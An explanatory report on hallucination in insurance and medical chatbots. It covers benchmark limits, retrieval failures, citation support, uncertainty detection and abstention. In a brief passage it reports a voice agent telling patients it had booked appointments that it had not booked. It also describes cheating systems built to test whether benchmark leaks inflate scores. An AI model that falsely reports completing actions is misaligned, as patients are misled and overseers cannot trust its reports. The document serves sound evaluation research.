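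### What INS-S1's 0.6% measures

Zhu and colleagues report that INS-S1 has a hallucination rate of 0.6% on HHEM, but HHEM doesn't measure how often an insurer's chatbot built on the model would give false answers.

Suppose a customer asks whether her home policy covers a burst pipe that flooded the house while she was away for six weeks. Page 3 of the policy covers burst pipes, but page 41 excludes water damage if the house has been empty for more than 30 days. The chatbot retrieves only page 3 and answers, "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes." HHEM should find that answer consistent with page 3. But the answer is false for this customer, and she may pay for repairs that the insurer will not refund.

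In Vectara's test, the model gets a short document in full and no specific question. A policy chatbot has to retrieve the right passages from the right version of a long contract, apply them to the customer's circumstances and mention any exclusion that affects the answer. It can fail at any of these steps without contradicting the text it was given.

INS-S1's training also included summarising articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and Vectara took most of the documents for its original leaderboard from the same collection. The model may therefore do better on those documents than on insurance contracts, although the shared source doesn't show that it saw any of the test documents during training.

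At such low rates, HHEM's mistakes also matter. If it detected half of all hallucinations and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.6% would mean a true rate of 1.2%. Two models with measured rates of 0.6% and 0.9% could therefore be equally faithful.

The 0.6% rate is still useful evidence that INS-S1 stays close to a short text, as any chatbot with retrieval grounding must. But the same model lost almost ten points on INSEva, so a model with a very low HHEM rate can give many wrong answers about insurance. To estimate the error rate for its own customers, an insurer would need to sample their real questions and check the answers against each customer's full policy.

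### Synthetic errors, leaked items and model judges

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are. Liao and colleagues object that errors written to deceive may differ from those models make spontaneously when reading patient records. A detector could learn to recognise GPT-4's style of false answer and then miss cases where a model confuses a suspected diagnosis with a confirmed one.

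Naturally occurring errors avoid this problem, but they depend on the model that made them. Liao and colleagues chose BioMistral-7B partly because it was prone to hallucination, so their collection may contain mistakes that newer models seldom make. OpenAI tests models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. These errors are more realistic than planted ones, but users can report only the errors they notice, and a patient may never discover that a chatbot gave the wrong dose.

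Public tests can also leak into a model's training text, and the model may then score well by remembering the answers. To guard against this, NOHARM published 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. It also tested two systems built to cheat, one with the published answers in its prompt and the other a small model trained on the published cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern, which is good evidence that leaks didn't inflate their scores.

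Most of these tests use model judges, whose reliability depends on the task. On 1,410 judgments about individual actions, NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That task is fairly easy because the physicians had already decided which actions were appropriate, and the grader only had to find them in the answer. It still often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

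Human graders aren't always reliable either. When three medical students checked 100 of BioMistral's answers, their agreement was only 0.29 on a similar scale, mainly because one was much stricter than the others. Changing the judge can also make scores from different versions of a test hard to compare. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes a release made mainly to recalibrate the model judge.

A benchmark can combine a rubric with a separate check for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of legal work, where an answer that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The same rule would make HealthBench much more informative about hallucination.

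A figure from a model judge can also be mistaken for a hallucination rate. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested 1,500 medical chatbots that people had built and shared through OpenAI's GPT Store. They found that 25–30% had low factual accuracy, defined as a score below 0.8 from a model judge. Each chatbot answered a single exam scenario five times, so the result shows that many did poorly on one question but doesn't measure how often any of them would mislead a patient. They also found almost no relationship between a chatbot's accuracy score and how many conversations people had with it, so popularity doesn't indicate which chatbots are safe.

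## Retrieval: answering from documents

Retrieval grounding gives a model relevant text when it answers, so the model relies less on what it learned in training. An insurer or hospital can also update the answers by replacing a document instead of retraining the model. Retrieval grounding can fail if the software finds the wrong passages or if the model misuses the right ones.

### From a policy to an answer

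Suppose a customer's two-year-old car is written off after an accident, and she asks her insurer's chatbot, "Will I get back the full price I paid?" Clause 5.2 of the base policy limits the payment to what the car was worth on the day of the accident. But she also bought an endorsement (an add-on that changes the base policy), which reads, "No deduction for depreciation applies to clause 5.2 for 48 months after purchase." The annotation guide in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which covers Quebec insurance contracts, states that an endorsement takes precedence over the general text of the policy, so the right answer is yes.

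Before any customer asks a question, software splits the insurer's documents into passages called chunks. Beauchemin, Gagnon and Khoury (2024), in *Quebec Automobile Insurance Question-Answering With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used chunks of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. Short chunks make the search more precise but can be hard to understand out of context. Their system therefore searched the chunks, then gave the model the larger article that each chunk came from.

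An embedding model, a program trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector. The Quebec system used 1,536 numbers per chunk. When a question arrives, the same program turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for chunks whose vectors point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

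Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each vector has only two numbers, with (3, 1) for the question, (2, 1) for clause 5.2 and (1, 2) for the endorsement. Clause 5.2 scores 7 / (√10 × √5), or 0.99, and the endorsement scores 5 / (√10 × √5), or 0.71. The endorsement scores lower because it refers to depreciation and a clause number, and mentions neither an accident nor a price.

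The software keeps only the highest-scoring chunks, five in the Quebec system. If four other chunks, such as those on hire cars and reporting an accident, also score above 0.71, the endorsement won't be among the five.

Some systems add a re-ranking step to catch such cases. The embedding model processes each passage separately from the question, but a re-ranking model processes the two together, so it is more likely to connect "depreciation" with "the full price I paid". Re-ranking is slower, so the software applies it only to a shortlist of search results. If the shortlist has ten passages and the endorsement came eleventh in the search, re-ranking can't recover it.

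*Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) tested re-ranking on ten questions about policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average faithfulness score was 0.35 without retrieval and 0.62 with vector search. The paper reports an average of 0.80 with re-ranking, but the ten scores it lists average 0.70. The whole gain from re-ranking comes from one question, about infectious disease reporting, where vector search alone had failed completely. Three other questions scored lower with re-ranking. The model was small and old. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives re-ranking better support. On US medical exam questions, the most effective set-up combined vector search, re-ranking and a step that rewrites the question before the search.

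Finally, the software puts the chosen passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. To get citations, developers usually label each passage and instruct the model to follow each statement with the label of the passage that supports it. The model generates these labels the same way as the rest of its text, so it can attach a real label to a statement that the passage doesn't support.

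If the search missed the endorsement, the chatbot might answer, "No, we pay what your car was worth on the day of the accident (clause 5.2)." Like the earlier answer about the burst pipe, this one is wrong even though it is faithful to the retrieved passages, including the clause it cites. If the car cost $40,000 and was worth $29,000 on the day of the accident, the customer could accept $11,000 too little.

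Developers can make the endorsement easier to find by adding context. *CLASH* (2026), a method for detecting contradictions between policy documents, has a model write a sentence of context to put before each clause. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. The model is given a summary of the document, the clause itself and the two clauses on either side. For the endorsement, it might write, "This changes how much the insurer pays when a car is a write-off," which should bring the endorsement's vector closer to the customer's question. An insurer could also link every endorsement to the clause it amends, so that the software always retrieves both.

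Another option is to skip the search and put the customer's whole policy in the prompt. Current models can process that much text, but they may still overlook part of it. In the Wisedocs test described earlier, leading models often left out something important when answering from long medical records.

### Where retrieval fails

The search can also return the wrong edition of a document. If the 2025 and 2026 editions of a policy differ only in the amount the customer pays towards each claim, their vectors will be almost identical, so ranking by similarity can't reliably pick the current one. The software has to filter by policy number and date before it searches. Beauchemin and colleagues removed repealed paragraphs from their legal sources by hand, which was practical because they had only 21 documents.

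Splitting a document into chunks can separate a table's values from their headings. Suppose a benefits table has columns for physiotherapy, dental care and glasses, and the software splits it just below the headings. The next chunk contains "$500, $1,200, $250" with nothing to show which limit applies to which benefit, so a model asked for the physiotherapy limit may give any of the three. Repeating the headings in every chunk of the table prevents this.

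Exceptions are harder to handle because they can depend on one another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a test policy modelled on construction insurance from the London market. Its rules on defects are:

1. The policy never pays to fix the defective part.
2. It pays for damage that the defect causes to other property.
3. It does not pay for damage that builders do only to reach the defect.
4. On projects of £100 million or more, it does pay for that access damage.
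5. Rule 4 does not apply if the defect was in the design.
6. On projects of £500 million or more, rule 5 does not apply.

Suppose builders on a £600 million project break through a wall with no defects to reach a badly designed beam. The policy pays for the wall. A chatbot that retrieves only rules 1 to 3 would wrongly say no. With rules 1 to 4 it would say yes, which is correct by luck, and with rules 1 to 5 it would wrongly say no again. Retrieving more of the policy can turn a right answer into a wrong one, unless the software retrieves the whole chain of rules.

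Passages can also contradict each other. If a help page gives customers 30 days to report a claim and the policy gives them 60, the model may use either figure without mentioning the other. The insurer has to decide which document takes precedence and build that into the system.

Even when retrieval finds the right passages, a model may answer from its training instead or add a detail that isn't in any of them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers can still contain hallucinations after retrieval, and its method checks each claim after the model writes the answer. A model can also rely too heavily on a passage that doesn't answer the question, as happened in Quebec.

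### Quebec car insurance

Beauchemin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, on 82 questions about car insurance in Quebec. They took the questions and expert answers from insurers' help pages, a regulator's practice exam and similar sources, and divided the answers into 288 items that a good reply should cover. A reply earned two points for covering an item fully and one for covering it partly, and lost a point for getting it wrong. One of the researchers, who had ten years of experience in Quebec insurance, graded the replies without knowing which set-up had produced them.

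| Set-up | Score | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.4% | 34 |
| Detailed prompt, no documents | 32.3% | 20 |
| Detailed prompt and laws | 27.8% | 20 |
| Laws and standard policy | 29.5% | 19 |
| Laws, standard policy and regulator's guidance | 34.2% | 18 |
| All of these and educational articles | 51.7% | 14 |

Retrieval from the full set of documents gave the best results, but most of the drop in false statements came from the prompt. A detailed prompt that described the model as a car insurance expert answering questions about Quebec reduced false statements from 34 to 20 by itself. Adding all the documents reduced them further, to 14. The documents had a much larger effect on the completeness of the answers, raising that score from 32.3% to 51.7%.

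Partial sets of documents sometimes made the answers worse. When asked how much liability insurance a driver should carry outside Quebec, GPT-4o correctly recommended $2 million with no documents. With only the laws, it defined liability insurance and gave no amount. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the answer in training and that the legal text displaced it. The model never declined to answer in any case they examined, although the prompt had not told it that it could.

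The researchers summarise their results as false statements in 5% to 13% of answered questions, but the 5% is 14 false statements as a share of the 288 points, not of the 82 questions. If each false statement was in a different answer, 17% of the answers contained one.

Two of the same researchers, Beauchemin and Khoury, later tested the system with users in *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026). They kept the retrieval design but replaced GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They recruited 154 students and employees of Laval University, who each had 30 minutes with the chatbot. Together, the participants received 3,759 answers. The ratings were positive for 81.9% of the answers, neutral for 15.3% and negative for 2.8%. The paper's text describes these as users' like and dislike ratings, but its table labels them sentiment analysis results,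 so it isn't clear how directly they reflect users' judgments.

Some participants who knew more about insurance noticed serious errors. One reported the chatbot had invented an exclusion in Quebec's standard car insurance policy. Another said it had referred to a different and very rare contract. A third received two contradictory answers to one question and said relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision.

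Both researchers have received grants from a Canadian insurance company. They conclude that the system is not ready for the public to use without supervision.

### What user ratings can detect

Users can judge whether an answer is clear and addresses their question. They can also notice when two answers contradict each other without knowing anything about insurance. But to recognise an invented exclusion, they have to know what the policy excludes, which is often what they are asking the chatbot. They are even less likely to notice that an answer has left out an endorsement.

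In the Quebec study, participants who knew less about insurance were more satisfied with the chatbot than those who knew more, but both groups trusted it about equally. Participants overall averaged 73 on a test of insurance literacy, compared with 54 for Quebec's population, so ordinary customers would probably notice fewer errors than the participants did.

The true rate of false answers could be higher or lower than 2.8%, the share of answers in the study that users rated negatively. Some of the 104 negative ratings may have been for answers that were correct but unhelpful. Users may also have missed false answers. If 5% of the 3,759 answers (188) were false and users noticed one in ten of these, they would have given about 19 answers a negative rating for being false, and the other 169 could have received positive ratings.

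A customer may discover the error only months later, when the insurer refuses a claim. To find errors sooner, an insurer could have an expert check a random sample of answers against each customer's full policy. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 300 answers would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of it. Ratings are still useful for finding confusing answers, and a negative rating is a good reason for an expert to review the answer.

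### Hippocratic AI's policy-quoting system

Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that talk to patients by phone. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, the company's own report, describe how these agents quote health insurers' policies with citations. The system tries to prevent several of the failures described above:

1. **Preparing documents.** The software splits each type of document differently. It keeps the structure of tables and carries their headings into each chunk.
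2. **Searching.** The company trained its embedding model on examples that included "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right one but don't answer the question. This helps the model to distinguish closely related policy clauses.
3. **Checking the passages.** A model judge removes retrieved passages that are irrelevant to the question.
4. **Checking the answer.** A second model judge compares the draft with the remaining passages. If it finds an unsupported statement, the system has to revise the draft.

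The company reports that the system quotes policies with 99.4% accuracy and that the two checks reduce hallucinations to 0.01% in offline tests, which don't use live calls. It doesn't give the number of test questions or define what counted as a hallucination. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 randomly chosen answers with no hallucinations.

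An accuracy of 99.4% means six in every thousand quotes were wrong, 60 times the reported hallucination rate. The two figures may come from different tests. If they are comparable, most of the wrong quotes were not hallucinations by the company's definition. Some may have been copied accurately but from the wrong clause.

Neither judge would reliably catch the error about the written-off car. The second judge compares the answer with the retrieved passages, and clause 5.2 supports the answer. The first judge could make matters worse by removing the endorsement as irrelevant, since it doesn't mention accidents or prices.

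The company also audited live calls about scheduling, a different task. In 0.49% of them, its agent told patients it had booked an appointment when it had not. A check against the scheduling system during the call lowered this to 0.13%. Both rates are higher than the 0.01% from the offline tests, but the tasks differ too much for these rates to show how often the agent misquotes policies to real patients.

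### Medical answers with and without retrieval

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval reduces hallucination by asking the same model the same questions with and without it. The questions came from Med-HALT, the test of planted falsehoods described earlier. The study compared five methods: asking the question alone, adding an instruction to be accurate, telling the model to think step by step, retrieving medical knowledge from a database, and searching the internet.

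Step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent improvement. Gemini 2.0 Thinking achieved the best result in the comparison when it used internet search, but search helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less. Kim and colleagues suggest that retrieval works less well when a model has difficulty reconciling the retrieved text with information from its training.

In tests of 11 models on seven tasks, step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. This helps explain the limits of retrieval, which can supply a missing fact but won't stop a model from placing a symptom after the treatment that relieved it. The tested models are now out of date, and many newer ones reason step by step without instructions,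 so asking them to probably helps less.

Kim and colleagues also found that general-purpose models hallucinated less than medical ones, with a median of 76.6% of answers free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for medical models. The comparison of retrieval set-ups on medical exam questions found that medical models made better use of retrieved evidence. Both findings can be true, because a model can gain more from documents and still make more errors overall.

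*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) looked for the stage at which retrieval fails. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Experts assessed whether the search found the necessary evidence, whether the model selected it and whether the answer contained the essential facts. They found that the retrieved passages were often irrelevant or covered too little of what the answer needed. The researchers then tested two remedies, rewriting the question before the search and filtering out irrelevant passages, on other questions and models, including GPT-5.4.

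A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a model used the documents it received, because it may have known the answers already. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose a measure that separates the two. They run the same prompt with and without the evidence and calculate the share of hallucinations that the evidence removes:

HDI = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀

Here h₀ is the hallucination rate without the evidence and h₁ is the rate with it. Suppose two models each have 87% of their claims supported when given the evidence, so h₁ is 13% for both. If h₀ is 65% for the first model and 16% for the second, the evidence removes 80% of the first model's hallucinations but only about 19% of the second's. The second model relies mostly on what it learned in training, so it may do well on familiar diseases but fail on a patient whose record differs from the usual pattern.

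Few researchers examine these stages separately. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviews 157 healthcare studies of retrieval published up to May 2026. Only 30% evaluated the search on its own, and 26% evaluated whether answers were faithful to the evidence. In 89% of the studies, all testing was offline, so there is little evidence on how these systems perform in clinics.

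### Whether cited sources support the answer

A citation helps a doctor or patient verify an answer only if the source supports it. Stanford researchers developed SourceCheckup to test this automatically. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and citations, and splits each answer into separate statements. For each statement, GPT-4 then judges whether at least one cited source supports it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the SourceCheckup study, reports that GPT-4's judgments agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

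Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, evaluated seven models using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their citations. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

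The unsupported statements probably clustered in some answers, as the hallucinations in clinical notes did. If they had been independent, 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported, but slightly more than half of all answers were.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives two examples of claims by an earlier model with web search that were unsupported by its sources. The model stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy.

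The 30% figure is not a hallucination rate, because a statement such as the defibrillator dose could be correct even though its citation doesn't support it. But the citation still fails at its main purpose, because a reader who follows the link can't verify the dose.

Patients may encounter this problem more often than doctors do. The early version of the study took questions from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to only 30% of the Reddit questions, the lowest share of the three sets. Real patients' questions are often vague and cover several medical problems, which makes it harder to find one source that answers them. Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so the percentages don't show how current products perform, but a hospital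 could apply the same method to any chatbot that cites sources.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup tests the first two. The chatbot's answer about the written-off car would pass both, because clause 5.2 exists and supports the answer, but it would fail the third because this customer's endorsement overrides the clause.

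## Uncertainty: spotting a guess and declining to answer

When retrieval finds nothing useful, a model may still write a definite answer. If software can detect that the answer is probably a guess, it can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Researchers call this abstention.

### Uncertainty and confident wording

A model's uncertainty is how widely it spreads probability across different answers. Suppose a customer asks about her deductible, the part of a claim she pays herself. The model's uncertainty is low if answers meaning "$500" have a total probability of 98%, and high if the probability is divided among $500, $1,000 and $250. Either way, the model may write, "Your deductible is $500," because it has to produce one answer and people usually state amounts in definite sentences.

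Asking a model how confident it is reveals little, because the reply is more generated text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model also rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. Typical ratings ranged from 90 to 100, depending on the model, and stayed above 80 even for wrong answers. The study also recorded the probability each model gave to the answer letter it chose.

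They compared the two signals using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and the letter's probability scored between 0.71 and 0.87. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores may not apply to current models.

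The letter's probability works well in an exam because the whole answer is a single token. A chatbot could word one answer as "$500", "five hundred dollars" or "you pay the first $500", and the probability is divided among all these wordings. A low probability for one sentence may therefore mean only that the answer can be worded in many ways.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring the spread across meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a procedure with three steps:

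1. **Sample.** The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random token choice switched on.
2. **Group.** It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. **Calculate.** It computes the entropy of the groups.

The formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose six of ten answers give the deductible as $500, three give $1,000 and one gives $250. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean $500, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If all ten give different amounts, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

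This simple version needs only the model's text, so a hospital or insurer can use it on a product whose inner workings it can't see. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

Long answers are harder to compare, because two drafts may cover different facts without disagreeing. The researchers therefore had a model split each paragraph into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. In a clinical note, the model might turn the line "no known allergies" into the question "What did the patient say about allergies?", and conflicting answers would suggest that the line was a guess.

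Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested are long out of date.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one test, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which made a model that answered correctly look uncertain. Whether such answers should count as the same depends on how they will be used. A customer filing an appeal, for example, needs to know whether "30 days" runs from the date of the letter or the date it arrived.

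High entropy doesn't prove that an answer is false, either. The $500 in the example may be correct, or the policy may have different deductibles for storms and burglaries, in which case the question has more than one right answer.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose the software retrieves last year's policy, which has a $500 deductible, but the customer's current deductible is $1,000. All ten answers give $500, so the entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong. The false line about topiramate in the migraine patient's chart would cause the same problem, because a model summarising the chart would repeat it in every sample.

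Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes from one attempt to the next. They call these "confabulations", using the term more narrowly than NIST does. They acknowledge that their method doesn't detect errors a model makes consistently.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that consistent errors can be common. When they tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on general knowledge questions, a substantial share of its answers had an entropy close to zero. Many of these were right and others were wrong, and no entropy threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all score zero.

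Medical questions may have a similar problem. In the earlier experiment with invented laboratory tests, chance was not the main cause of the models' errors, so a model may accept the same false detail in every sample.

### Reading a model's internal activations

As a model processes a question, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether the answer is likely to be right. A common design is logistic regression:

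P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and developers adjust the numbers w and b until the probe's estimates fit a set of examples.

Phillips and colleagues trained a correctness probe on questions for which they knew whether the model's answer was right, and a semantic entropy probe to predict whether the entropy would be high or low across ten sampled answers. Both probes use the activations from just before the model starts its answer, so a tool could decline without generating any text. Probes therefore need much less computation than semantic entropy, which requires generating ten extra answers and comparing their meanings.

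A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict entropy, so, like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model makes consistently. A probe trained to predict correctness can avoid this problem. For Qwen3 4B on general knowledge questions, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy, and it gave different scores to answers whose entropy was zero.

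However, a correctness probe has to be trained on questions with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar probe performed worse on types of question it had not been trained on, so a probe trained on exam questions could fail on patients' messages. Companies that sell online access to their models rarely reveal activations, so probes are mainly an option for those developers and for organisations that run open models.

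### Results on medical questions

Phillips and colleagues also tested these methods on two sets of medical questions. BioASQ covers biomedical research, and MedicalQA consists of exam questions without the answer options. The table gives the average AUROC for four small open models.

| Method | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact wording | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.70 |
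| Semantic entropy probe | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Correctness probe | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy did best on both sets, but at a score of 0.76, a wrong answer still looks more certain than a right one in about a quarter of comparisons. The models answered only 17% to 23% of MedicalQA questions correctly.

The researchers conclude that combining entropy with a correctness probe generally improves results, but their detailed figures don't support this for semantic entropy on medical questions. Adding the probe lowered the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. The combination did help the two entropy measures that need less computation. Each model's test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

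*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical specialties and also found that semantic entropy worked best overall. It distinguishes ranking from calibration. A method ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and it is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a confidence of 75% are right 75% of the time. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the best at ranking but among the worst at calibration. An organisation that sets a confidence threshold of 75% needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

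Testoni and Calixto also tried a method that takes less computation, for models that write out their reasoning. It counts the tokens and self-directed questions in the reasoning and how often "Wait" appears. On the two models they tested, it performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question.

Scores can vary widely with the model and set-up. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.831 for semantic entropy on BioASQ, using Falcon-7B, a 2023 model. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts the accuracy and confidence of models answering medical questions. A single threshold may therefore protect some patients less well than others.

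### Choosing when to answer

A confidence score is useful only with a rule for acting on it. Kalai and colleagues, who showed that most tests reward guessing, propose telling models to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With t at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Their 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

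p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should give it. In the deductible example, six of the ten answers were $500. If the insurer treats this as a 60% chance that $500 is right, the expected score is −0.6 and the chatbot should decline.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests, but a hospital or insurer can use the same reasoning. If a wrong answer about cover does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 90%. Kalai and colleagues also point out that retrieval doesn't remove the need for such a rule, because a search can fail to find a reliable answer.

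The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate. In the exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated its confidence above 98 out of 100, the best cut-off the researchers could find, for 91% of its wrong answers. A 75% threshold based on those ratings would have stopped almost none of its errors.

An organisation can instead set the threshold from its own data. Phillips and colleagues took questions with known answers, chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on answered questions within a target, and then tested it on new questions. With semantic entropy on BioASQ, the actual error rate missed the target by 11 percentage points on average. For one model, Ministral 8B, error rates were well above the target when the target was strict. A hospital that sets a threshold this way should check it on new questions before relying on it.

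When a tool's confidence falls below the threshold, it can send the case for further review instead of refusing to answer. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that samples several sets of possible diagnoses and calculates their entropy. If the entropy is too high, the system marks the case as uncertain and sends it for review before the user sees the result.

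### Conformal methods

Refusing a whole answer can waste the parts that are right. Conformal methods delete only the doubtful statements, using a threshold chosen to keep errors below a set level. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) credits Mohri and Hashimoto with developing this approach for language models in 2024. Suppose an insurer wants at least 90% of its chatbot's answers to contain no false statements:

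1. Experts take 99 of the chatbot's answers to typical questions and mark each statement as true or false.
2. Software gives every statement a confidence score, for example from semantic entropy.
3. For each answer, the software records the highest score of any false statement, or zero if there are none.
4. It sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.82.
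5. In each new answer, it deletes every statement that scores 0.82 or less.

In general, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of marked answers and α is the share of answers that may contain an error. The method guarantees:

P(every remaining statement is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee works because a new answer's highest-scoring false statement is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th recorded score, in which case the software deletes it and every other false statement in the answer.

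This depends on an assumption called exchangeability, as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes. New questions must resemble the marked ones as if all of them had been drawn at random from the same pool. An insurer that marks answers about car policies and then launches travel insurance breaks the assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds. A hospital could break it by opening a chatbot for adults to the parents of young children.

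Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all questions. An insurer could meet the 90% target overall while making many more errors about one product than about others. An answer also counts as a success if the software has deleted every statement from it.

Deleting a true statement can make an answer misleading. Suppose a customer asks about physiotherapy, and the chatbot drafts three statements: the policy covers it (score 0.97), the limit is $500 a year (0.90), and the customer needs a doctor's referral first (0.70). If the threshold is 0.82, the software deletes the statement about the referral. If that statement was true, the customer may book treatment without a referral and have the claim refused, even though the remaining answer contains nothing false.

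Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that existing conformal methods often discard many true statements. Their method combines confidence scores from several models and sets a separate threshold for each group. In their experiments, it met the chosen level while keeping substantially more of the true statements.

Testoni and Calixto tested another kind of conformal method on medical exam questions. It gives a set of possible answers instead of deleting statements, and the set should include the right answer 90% of the time.

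| Model | Sets that included the right answer | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in every specialty and question type. Its answer sets usually contained a single option, so a doctor would have seen few signs of uncertainty. The medical model OpenBioLLM met the target overall, but its average hid a weak area: it reached only 86.2% on infectious diseases.

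### Training INS-S1 to refuse

Another approach is to train the model to decline, because models often answer when they shouldn't. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) changed medical questions so that important information was missing, then compared a model's decisions to abstain with human judgments. When the model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time, but it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they thought it should. These percentages could come from as few as 5 out of 7 and 5 out of 38 cases, so they may be imprecise.

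Zhu and colleagues included refusals in the training of INS-S1, the insurance model whose test scores appeared earlier. They began with examples of four skills:

- **Recognising missing evidence.** The model learned to refuse when a text didn't contain the answer, using a Chinese collection of legal reading exercises.
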